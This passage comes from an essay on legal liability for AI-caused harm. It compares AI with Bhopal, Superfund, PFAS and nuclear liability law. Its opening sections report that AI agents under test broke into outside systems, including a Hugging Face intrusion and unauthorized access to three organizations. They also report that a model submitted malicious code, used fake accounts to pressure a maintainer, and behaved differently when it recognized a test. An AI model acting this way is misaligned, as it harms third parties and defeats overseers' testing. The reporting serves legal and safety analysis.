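Even a state attorney general has reported trouble getting the records. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. A private victim could usually demand documents only after filing a suit, and would first have to know whom to sue.

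A jury needs an expert to explain the logs. Ramakrishnan warns that many of the people qualified to do so used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. He cites METR, one of the two research groups that independently investigated the Hugging Face incident, as an organization with several such former employees. These ties may make it hard for a plaintiff to find an expert willing to testify against a developer, though they don't make METR's findings wrong.

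Liability can worsen the shortage of evidence. OpenAI's August account is among the best evidence against the company, and a company that had investigated less thoroughly, or published less, would now be harder to sue. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The advice is sensible, but the resulting records may protect the company better than they reveal what went wrong. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that harm someone and fail to discover or disclose it. He doubts that this would fully solve the problem and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers before an accident.

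Anthropic's disclosures show that victims may learn of an incident only if the AI company is willing to look for it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no connection. Without the review, those two organizations would not have known that they had a possible claim.

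The nonprofits' complaint lists later incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. Neither resembles a catastrophe, but such incidents make it harder for any developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

### When the tester and the developer differ

In OpenAI's case, the developer ran the test. In a similar failure in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

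The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

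The two accounts agree that the model behaved badly, but the test conditions matter just as much for liability. The attack would probably not have reached anyone if the institute had kept the model offline, and it might not have happened if Anthropic had trained the model better, so each party's contribution was a cause in the ordinary legal sense. If the attack had done damage, a victim could have argued that the institute was careless to connect the model to the internet and that Anthropic was careless to supply it in that state, and the two could have blamed each other.

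A British victim could sue the government for its employees' negligence much as if it were a private employer. An American victim suing in the United States would first have to overcome the immunity that protects foreign governments from most lawsuits. Anthropic might then be the only practical defendant, even if a court thought the institute more at fault.

The replays also show why cause is hard to prove. A victim's expert might run the same scenario on a better model to show that better training would have prevented an attack. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. A lower attack rate in a replay could therefore mean that the model is safer, or only that it recognizes the replay as a test.

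### A chatbot company and its upstream supplier

The third case reached a judge. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on similar technology at Google before starting Character Technologies, and in 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's models.

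Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, and product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn. She argued that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology went into the product. She also argued that it was liable for knowingly assisting Character Technologies, partly by supplying computing infrastructure.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, including both theories of Google's liability. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. But she dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires deliberate or reckless conduct toward the victim.

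A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google or Character Technologies had done anything wrong. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the app caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the theory against Google.

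The ruling still counts against the idea that a long chain protects upstream companies, but the supplier in that case had unusually close ties to the firm below it. The waterworks developer barely knew its customer and had prohibited the use, so it would have a much better chance of getting out of the case early.

### Other people's crimes and several sufficient causes

Sometimes a person commits the harmful act after using a model. In another suit that Ramakrishnan discusses, filed in December 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. Defendants in such cases argue that the killer's crime, not their product, caused the death. American courts often accept that argument unless the crime was foreseeable, in which case a careless defendant may be liable along with the killer.

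AI developers publish assessments of how criminals might misuse their models, so if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. A victim would still have to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented or reduced the harm.

Causation is hard to prove when any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose an attacker gets the same crucial instructions from chatbots made by three companies. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would have happened without its help, which is the situation Beck described.

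Courts have long had rules for harms with more than one possible cause. If two careless people start separate fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, both are liable. In a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's highest court made each of them prove that the shot was not his. These rules could apply to the three chatbot companies if the victims could show that all three had been careless. They are much less useful to the victims if the attacker could have found the instructions in a library, because the companies would then argue that their carelessness made no difference.

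The Hugging Face intrusion avoids this problem. Hundreds of agents took part, and it may be impossible to say which ones were necessary. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so the answer wouldn't change who was responsible.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule to address the difficulty of proving carelessness. If a victim shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He offers two tests for a malfunction: whether the conduct would have been a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person had done it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. Under a stricter version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

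Courts already do something similar with defective products, and with accidents that usually happen only when someone is careless, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. European product liability law includes presumptions of defect for the same purpose.

OpenAI's intrusion would easily count as a malfunction under the first test, and Hugging Face could take the question of carelessness to a jury without calling an expert. But OpenAI has already published more evidence about carelessness than about any other part of the case, so the malfunction rule would be more useful to someone harmed by a developer that had published nothing. The rule also would not create a duty to prevent purely financial loss. For that, Hugging Face would need courts to adopt Ramakrishnan's separate proposal, a duty to guard against AI agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if people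 did them. It would have a strong claim if courts made both changes.

The rule also assumes that such misconduct usually results from carelessness. If every major developer has had similar incidents, as Pusateri's reply implies, either the whole industry has been careless or models sometimes do this despite reasonable care. The basic version of the rule allows a jury to find carelessness but does not require it, so the jury could hear evidence for both explanations.

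It works less well when several parties shape the model's behavior. In the British test, Claude's conduct would count as a malfunction, but that alone would not show whether Anthropic or the institute had been careless. In the waterworks case, a person who trusted a false sensor reading would probably have made a mistake rather than committed a crime. The victims would have to rely on the expectation that a dosing system will not poison people, and the developer would answer that the fine-tuner created the dosing system.

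### Human decisions behind "rogue" AI

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) objects to describing the July intrusion as a model going rogue. She argues that this description turns a company's failure to control its own test into an advertisement for its models' power. She also argues that it encourages legislators to require shutdown switches when they should address the company's choices, including its decision to run the models without their usual safeguards. The attorney general's complaint similarly calls the attack "entirely foreseeable."

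OpenAI's later account supports much of this criticism, since it describes missed warnings and monitors the company did not use. Klonick goes too far when she writes that "someone left the door open," because OpenAI reported that the models found previously unknown flaws. Still, a company that tests hacking ability should expect a capable model to look for such flaws.

Klonick thinks existing law is inadequate. She found "no clear liability" for what OpenAI had done and called for mandatory incident reports, independent audits and rules covering harm to third parties. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University makes a better case for existing law. He told a Senate hearing that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply established principles to new situations. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability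 for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability but thinks courts need to extend it. So even people who trust the common law want to change what a victim must prove, which fits the weaker version of Beck's thesis.

The July intrusion is nonetheless a poor example of responsibility diffusing across many firms. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, switched off the safeguards and held the logs. It identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face reported the attack, and the state sued it less than four months later. There has never been doubt about who ran the test, partly because OpenAI filled nearly every role that the waterworks case divides among four companies. It is still unsettled whether OpenAI broke a law and whether the victims can recover their losses.

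## Chemicals: Bhopal and what followed

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide factory in the central Indian city of Bhopal leaked an estimated 27 to 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the crowded neighborhoods beside it. More than half a million people breathed it, and thousands died within days. Everyone knew which factory the gas came from, but people have argued for 42 years about which company should answer for it.

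### Who owned, designed and ran the plant

The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American chemical company Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9 percent of that company, and Indian investors, including the government, owned most of the rest. According to Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024), a campaigning report marking the disaster's 40th anniversary, the Indian company reported to a Hong Kong-based subsidiary of the American one, and four of that subsidiary's senior managers sat on the Indian company's board.

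The two sides gave a New York court conflicting accounts of how the plant was designed. Judge John Keenan (1986) set out both in *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*. Union Carbide, the parent company, had supplied the basic process design under a 1973 agreement. The victims' lawyers said that the Indian engineers had made no substantive changes to it and that a Union Carbide engineer, John Couvaras, had supervised their work. The company replied that its design was only a starting point. It said that an engineering firm in Bombay had done the detailed design for the Indian subsidiary, and that detailed design takes about 80 percent of the hours in such a project.

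Union Carbide, its Indian subsidiary and the state had all had warnings about the plant. Indian staff ran it, and the last American employee left in 1982. Union Carbide had trained 40 of the workers in West Virginia and inspected the plant three times between 1979 and 1982. The last inspection, in May 1982, reported "major" safety concerns. Union Carbide said that the subsidiary had requested the inspection and was solely responsible for fixing the problems. Indian officials also inspected the plant, and they investigated after one leak killed a worker in 1981 and another put at least 25 people in the hospital in 1982.

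The question of which company controlled Couvaras's work stayed open for decades. In 1986 the defense described him as primarily an employee of the Indian company. In 2014, in a later suit over pollution from the plant, he told an American court that he had worked for the parent and supervised construction on its behalf. Amnesty International reports that in 2016 the appeals court accepted his statement but ruled that the parent was not liable for what he did because it had "loaned" him to its subsidiary.

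### Neglect or sabotage

Water got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) attributes this to a faulty valve that let in a ton of water meant for cleaning pipes. Three weeks earlier, staff had turned off the scrubber that should have neutralized escaping gas. The flare that should have burned the gas had been out of service for three months, and somebody had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere in the plant. The factory was losing money, and managers had been trying to sell it since July.

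Union Carbide blamed sabotage, at first suggesting Sikh extremists and later a disgruntled employee. Broughton reports that numerous independent sources rejected the theory. Even if it were true, it would explain only how the water got in. A company that stores tons of a lethal chemical should expect that water might reach it, which is why the plant had a scrubber, a flare and a refrigeration unit.

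Engineers have questioned whether the scrubber and flare could have handled so large a release even if they had been working. If they could not, some of the fault lies with the design and with the decision to store so much of the chemical. Large German and Japanese chemical companies would not keep it in large tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. A former head of the subsidiary's pesticide division swore that he had warned against using large tanks and that the parent company had overruled him. Another executive denied this and called him a paid consultant to the victims' lawyers. Keenan left the dispute to be resolved at trial, but the trial never took place.

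### Which country's courts

American lawyers began filing suits within days, and 145 eventually reached Keenan's court, on behalf of about 200,000 people. India passed a law making its government the victims' sole representative, then sued in New York as well. The government argued that Indian courts were too slow and ill-equipped for the case, while Union Carbide praised them.

Keenan sent the case to India in 1986, under a doctrine that lets a court decline a case when another country's courts are adequate and much more convenient. Most of the witnesses and records were in India, many documents would have needed translating, and Indian agencies had regulated the plant. He added that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism". His reasoning on convenience was conventional, though it gave little weight to the fact that the defendant parent company's headquarters, and much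 of the evidence about what it knew, were in the United States.

He tried to protect the victims by requiring Union Carbide to accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, pay any judgment they reached fairly, and hand over evidence under America's broad disclosure rules. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987), a digest of the appeal, reports that the higher court kept the first condition and struck out the other two. The court thought that New York law already made foreign judgments enforceable and that binding only one side to American disclosure was unfair.

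The disclosure condition might have changed the outcome. Union Carbide had studies from 1963 and 1970 on the gas's effects, and a confidential 1974 report warning that inhaling it would probably cause "major residual injury" even with prompt treatment. In 1988, India's Supreme Court ordered the companies to produce their studies of the chemical. According to Amnesty International, Union Carbide did not disclose the two studies or the report during the settlement talks. Survivors' groups obtained the report only in 2011, through American disclosure rules in the pollution suit, and found the two studies online in 2014.

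Victims brought more suits against Union Carbide in the United States, and Keenan eventually dismissed those too. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) traces how the victims' claims failed in American courts.

### The settlement and what victims received

India sued Union Carbide in a Bhopal court for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, while still fighting over interim payments, the two sides settled for $470 million without consulting the victims. The Supreme Court approved the settlement, and Union Carbide's shares rose 7 percent.

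*Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2023) records the judges' later explanation of the settlement, which is more persuasive than the amount. Victims needed money urgently. The Indian subsidiary had assets of only about 1 billion rupees ($63 million at the settlement's exchange rate), so any larger judgment would have had to be collected in the United States. Indian law had recently favored victims by making hazardous businesses liable without fault and with no exceptions, but the judges feared that American courts might refuse to enforce an award based on that rule.

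The settlement was based on an assumed death toll of about 3,000. Later estimates differ, and Outlook India's *40 Years Since Bhopal Gas Tragedy* gives four of the figures below.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Union Carbide | 5,200 |
| Indian government | 5,295 in its 2010 petition; 5,479 in another count |
| Madhya Pradesh state government | 15,342 |
| Survivors' organizations | 19,417 up to 2009 |
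| Broughton | About 3,800 immediately; 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths reported over the next two decades |
| Amnesty International | More than 22,000 |

Much of the gap between death tolls depends on whether they include people who died of gas-related illness years later. It is hard to establish whether the gas caused any one of those deaths.

By October 2003, officials had awarded compensation to 554,895 injured people and 15,310 survivors of those killed. An equal split of the $470 million would have given each about $820. Interest and a stronger dollar eventually raised the total paid to more than 30 billion rupees, or about 54,000 rupees each. Amnesty International calculates that 93 percent of victims received the lowest award, worth about $1,500 at the 1989 exchange rate, plus a later top-up. Broughton puts the average award for families of the dead at $2,200.

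In 2010 the Indian government asked the Supreme Court for more compensation, and in 2023 the court refused. The judges noted that the government had not alleged fraud, that the fund had run a surplus, and that an official had found the awards were nearly six times those in road accident cases. The court had ordered the government in 1991 to buy insurance for future victims, and the judges called its failure to do so "gross negligence." The surplus is weak evidence that victims received enough, because it depended on how officials classified injuries. Survivors' groups cite government figures showing that officials classed 94.5 percent of gas-related cancer cases as minor injuries.

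### Convictions and a new owner

Police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, four days after the leak and released him the same day. He left India and never returned to face trial. Union Carbide did not appear in the criminal court either, although it had told Judge Keenan that it accepted Indian jurisdiction over the civil claims. In June 2010 the court convicted the Indian subsidiary and seven Indian managers of causing death by negligence. The managers were each sentenced to two years in prison, but they appealed, and none had served the sentence by 2024.

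The court found that these managers could have prevented the disaster, so they were not scapegoats. But it never tested what the parent company could have done. Union Carbide has since said that "all the appropriate people" were convicted, which is hard to reconcile with its claim of sabotage.

Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001 for $11.6 billion and kept it as a separate subsidiary. Amnesty International argues that the deal was in effect a merger and that Dow took on Union Carbide's liabilities. Dow's position is that a shareholder does not inherit its subsidiary's debts, which is the ordinary rule. Union Carbide remained a large business after the purchase, with sales of $5.4 billion in 2022. Dow appeared before the Bhopal criminal court in 2023, after seven summonses, and argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction over it.

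The site is still contaminated. Contractors removed 337 tonnes of waste in January 2025 and had burned it by June, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026) reports that, according to survivors, the state has not sought environmental compensation from Dow or Union Carbide.

### Superfund

The United States had already adopted a much tougher rule for contaminated land. Congress passed the Superfund law in December 1980, after toxic waste surfaced in Love Canal, a neighborhood built around an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls. The law covers four groups: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the dumping happened, businesses that arranged for the disposal of their waste there, and transporters who chose the site. They are liable without proof of carelessness, usually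 for the whole cleanup, even if the dumping was legal at the time.

The law also deals with two of the problems at Bhopal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can demand a company's records about its waste. A company can contract with another firm to reimburse it, but it remains liable to the government.

Corporate structure still gives parent companies some protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a polluting subsidiary, but is liable if its own people managed the facility's pollution or waste. Under that test, Union Carbide's inspections and Couvaras's work would have been central evidence.

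Suppliers can also escape liability. Shell sold pesticides to a distributor in California, knowing that some spilled during delivery. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that Shell had not arranged for disposal, because Shell meant to sell a useful product. The Court also let two railroads that owned part of the land pay only 9 percent of the cleanup cost. The distributor had gone out of business, so the public had to pay most of the cost.

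The EPA has put about 1,800 sites on its national priority list. It has finished building the cleanup systems at more than 1,200 and removed roughly 460 from the list. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that cleanups reduced birth defects by roughly 20 to 25 percent among babies whose mothers lived within two kilometers of a site. An earlier study by Greenstone and Justin Gallagher found little effect on local house prices.

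Litigation was expensive. RAND reported in 1992 that insurers had spent 88 percent of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs, while five very large industrial firms had spent 21 percent of theirs. The insurers' figure exaggerates the waste, since paying for a policyholder's defense is part of an insurer's job. But a follow-up study of 18 sites found that private companies had spent about a third of their outlays on transaction costs.

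Responsible companies have carried out roughly 70 percent of the long-term cleanups. At many of the other sites, no responsible party is left that can pay. A tax on the oil and chemical industries funded those cleanups until it lapsed at the end of 1995. Congress restored it only in 2021 and 2022, and general taxpayers covered most of the cost in between. The law also told the EPA to make hazardous industries prove in advance that they could pay for cleanups. Four decades later, the agency had declined to impose this requirement on the main industries it considered.

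Superfund pays to clean up polluted land and restore natural resources, but it does not compensate people whom the pollution made ill. They must sue under ordinary law and prove what caused their illness.

### PFAS and the separation of Chemours

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that barely break down in nature. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon in West Virginia, and the chemical got into the drinking water. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA's risks.

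Residents solved the problem of proof through an unusual settlement with DuPont. It created a panel of independent scientists, and DuPont agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it. Around 69,000 people took part in a health survey. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, and about 3,500 people pursued claims.

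In July 2015, DuPont spun off its performance chemicals business to its shareholders as a new company, Chemours. Chemours took on the related liabilities, promised to indemnify DuPont, and paid it a dividend of about $3.9 billion. Chemours later alleged that DuPont had put the maximum realistic cost of the residents' injury claims at $128 million. The two companies settled those claims in 2017 for $671 million.

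Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, but Delaware's courts sent the dispute to private arbitration, as the separation agreement required. In 2021 Chemours agreed with DuPont's successors to split certain PFAS costs equally, up to $4 billion in total. By then, DuPont had merged with Dow, the owner of Union Carbide, and the combined group had broken into three companies.

The main settlements reached since then run well beyond 2026:

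- Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another successor, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.185 billion to public water systems. A court gave final approval in February 2024.
- 3M, which made PFAS and was not part of the DuPont group, agreed to pay water systems at least $10.3 billion. A court approved the deal in March 2024, and payments continue until 2036.
- In August 2025, the three DuPont companies agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years and to fund cleanups. They also promised a $475 million reserve in case one of them fails.

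The water settlements do not compensate people for illness. In 2024 the EPA also brought PFOA and a related chemical under Superfund.

The separation therefore did not free DuPont from its liabilities, largely because DuPont had used the chemical for decades and its successors still had enough money to be worth suing. But it added years of argument over who would pay, and New Jersey thought the risk of insolvency serious enough to demand a reserve.

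### What carries over to AI

Union Carbide's main defense was that others had done 80 percent of the design work and that Indian staff ran the plant. An AI developer would find this defense harder to use. In the waterworks case, the fine-tuner used 1/150,000 as much computation as the developer, and a developer that hosts its own model can correct it or switch it off at any time. A developer that publishes its weights is closer to Union Carbide's position, because it hands over a design that others adapt and operate.

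A court might also decide differently where to hear the case. Keenan sent the Bhopal victims' case to India mainly because the evidence was there. If an American AI model caused a mass poisoning in an Indian city, the sensors and the injured would be in India, but the training records, test results and engineers would probably be in California. The developer could still argue that foreign victims' choice of an American court deserves less weight, and that Indian regulators have a greater interest in the case.

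The closest parallel between Bhopal and AI is withheld evidence. Union Carbide had toxicity studies for years before the leak, but victims settled without seeing them. Victims of an AI disaster could likewise have to decide whether to settle before seeing the developer's unpublished safety tests, unless a law or court compels their disclosure in time.

Superfund is harder to copy for AI. A contaminated site stays where it is and has an owner, and a laboratory can identify what is in the soil. PFOA stays in people's blood for years. An AI system can run in many places at once, and its developer can replace it overnight. Unless someone has kept the logs and the exact version of the model, investigators may not be able to tell what caused the harm. A legislature could attach liability to a model version instead of a place, covering whoever trained, altered or deployed it, but it would first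 have to require them to keep those records.

The *Bestfoods* test and the Chemours separation suggest when a corporate structure would protect an AI company. A developer that trains a dangerous model and later moves it into a new company would still be liable for any carelessness in training it. A parent company would be much better protected if a thinly funded subsidiary had done the training from the start, using its own staff and making its own safety decisions.

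## Nuclear power: one operator liable, suppliers protected

After Bhopal, no court decided whether the plant's parent company was responsible. The legislators who wrote the first nuclear laws in the late 1950s expected such disputes and settled them in advance. They made the company that operates a reactor liable for any accident and protected the firms that design, build and supply it, an arrangement lawyers call channelling.

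The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official commentary on the treaty that covers most of Western Europe, explains why the operator alone is liable. Several firms could share responsibility for an accident, and victims would have "great difficulty" establishing which was legally liable. This is close to Beck's argument, but governments had designed a treaty around it in 1960, 26 years before *Risk Society*. They chose the operator because it is in the best position to keep the plant safe. Making only the operator liable also lets insurers put all their money behind one policy per plant, instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers who need cover for the same accident.

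Industry had its own reasons to want protection from accident claims. A US government study in 1957 estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million. American suppliers also wanted to sell reactors in Western Europe without facing claims over accidents there, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability*. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Its two aims, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), were to make sure there was money for victims and to remove barriers that kept private companies out of nuclear power.

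### How Price-Anderson pays

The operator of each American nuclear site must hold $500 million of private liability insurance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that a single pool of insurers sells all of it, for an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant caused the accident. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The scheme covers 95 reactors, including a closed one at San Onofre in California, so the most that victims of an accident at one reactor could collect is:

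$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

Victims might have to wait for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that an owner need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years, although the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money. If the damage may exceed the liability limit, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15 percent of the limit, about $2.4 billion. The plan must reserve money for illnesses that appear years later, which the Bhopal settlement handled badly.

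The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3 billion unless Congress passes a new law. The act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, requires the president to propose a compensation plan within 90 days of a court's finding that the money may run out. Congress promises "full and prompt compensation" and may tax reactor owners or use general revenue to provide it. The Supreme Court relied partly on this promise when it upheld the cap in 1978, but nobody can force a later Congress to keep that promise.

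The government originally covered much more of the cost. In 1957, operators' insurance covered the first $60 million and public funds the next $500 million (Faure and Vanden Borre, *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, 2008). Since a 1975 amendment, the owners' shared payments have replaced that public money. In March 2024 Congress extended the scheme for newly licensed reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

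Owners would also struggle to avoid paying by putting a reactor in a thinly funded subsidiary. The license requires insurance, and if the NRC guarantees an owner's payments, it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenue in return. By 2004, enough limited liability companies had bought reactors that Congress's auditors examined their insurance duties in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*.

No American accident has required money from the second layer. The largest test of the system so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

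Three Mile Island also exposed a gap in the act. Operators can argue that they were not at fault unless the NRC finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that this one was not. Even when operators have waived that defense, victims must prove that radiation caused their illness. About 2,000 residents who blamed the accident for their illnesses lost in court, largely because they could not prove that they had received high enough doses. Beck objected to the same burden of proof in Germany's genetic engineering law.

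### Legal and economic channelling

Victims can sue only the operator under the Paris Convention and the similar Vienna Convention of 1963, which has members in Eastern Europe and Latin America. This rule is called legal channelling. The operator is strictly liable, and it can recover what it pays from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. It can also recover from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

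The United States uses economic channelling instead. Victims may still sue a reactor's designer under ordinary law, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is found liable. The standard federal agreement, published in the eCFR, protects the licensee "and any other person who may be liable".

The difference hardly affects victims' compensation, but it could affect what they learn. An American plaintiff who sues the designer can demand its records and question its engineers, and a court can find the designer careless even though someone else's insurance pays. If the law lets victims sue only the operator, they have fewer ways to obtain the designer's records.

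The American scheme also provides far more money. European governments agreed in 2004 to raise the operator's minimum liability to €700 million, but the change took effect only in January 2022. Faure and Vanden Borre say the delay was partly because operators could not find insurance for the larger amount.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. A simple estimate of its yearly value per reactor is:

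yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap × average damage above the cap

Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, about $74 billion more than the American limit. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy is about $740,000. If it is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $7.4 million. (Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. This would reduce both figures by more than 40 percent.)

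Published estimates differ even more. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. For the country's 94 licensed reactors, these estimates imply a total of $56 million to $2 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation. Very large accidents are too rare for economists to narrow the range much from experience.

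### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A 1961 law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable without limit and exempted its suppliers. The law excuses an operator after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply that exception.

Victims therefore knew whom to claim from and did not have to prove carelessness. Within weeks, TEPCO began paying provisional compensation of up to 1 million yen (then about $12,000) per evacuated household. A government committee published guidelines that let most people claim without a lawsuit. By 2025 TEPCO had paid more than 11 trillion yen, including reimbursements for decontaminating land. Many evacuees thought the payments were too low, but the victims of Bhopal waited much longer and received much less.

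Insurance and TEPCO's savings provided less than half of that money. The law required cover of 120 billion yen for the site, about 1 percent of what TEPCO has paid. A year before the accident, the company had net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen. In 2011 the government created a public body to finance the compensation, and in 2012 that body put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO in return for a majority of the votes. By late 2023 the government expected compensation, cleanup and decommissioning to cost 23.4 trillion yen.

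TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying much of the support over decades, largely from electricity bills, while taxpayers cover the interest. Japan in effect set up a mutual pool after its accident, whereas the United States set one up in advance. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but unlimited liability did not bankrupt the company, because the state kept it in business to pay the victims.

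The suppliers paid none of this. The American company General Electric had designed the first reactors, and Toshiba and Hitachi had helped build the plant. Nearly 4,000 people sued all three in Tokyo for a token 100 yen each. The court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator could be liable, and the last appeal failed in 2019. Residents and businesses from Fukushima also sued General Electric in Massachusetts over the reactors' design. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020 under the doctrine that had sent the Bhopal case to India. It considered Japan an adequate place to sue because victims could get compensation from TEPCO there, even though Japanese law would not hold General Electric liable. No court in either case decided whether the design had contributed to the meltdowns.

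Attempts to hold individuals responsible also failed. Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's former executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. It was the only criminal case to arise from the disaster, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* reports that a court acquitted three executives in 2019. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive, according to the same article.

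Shareholders had more success for a while. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen for failing to prevent the disaster. Johnston (2022), in *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, reported that no court had previously held the company's former management liable. The four could never have paid that much, and the money would have gone to the company, not directly to the evacuees.

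The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) explains that the case depended on an official 2002 earthquake assessment, which implied that a tsunami of more than 15 meters was possible. The judges decided that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami from that assessment. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable for neglecting safety, since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, which had already ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable to evacuees.

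The Fukushima victims had a company they could hold liable and received substantial compensation, but there was little accountability. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament questioned executives and officials in public and in 2012 called the disaster man-made, but it had no power to punish anyone.

### India lets operators recover from suppliers

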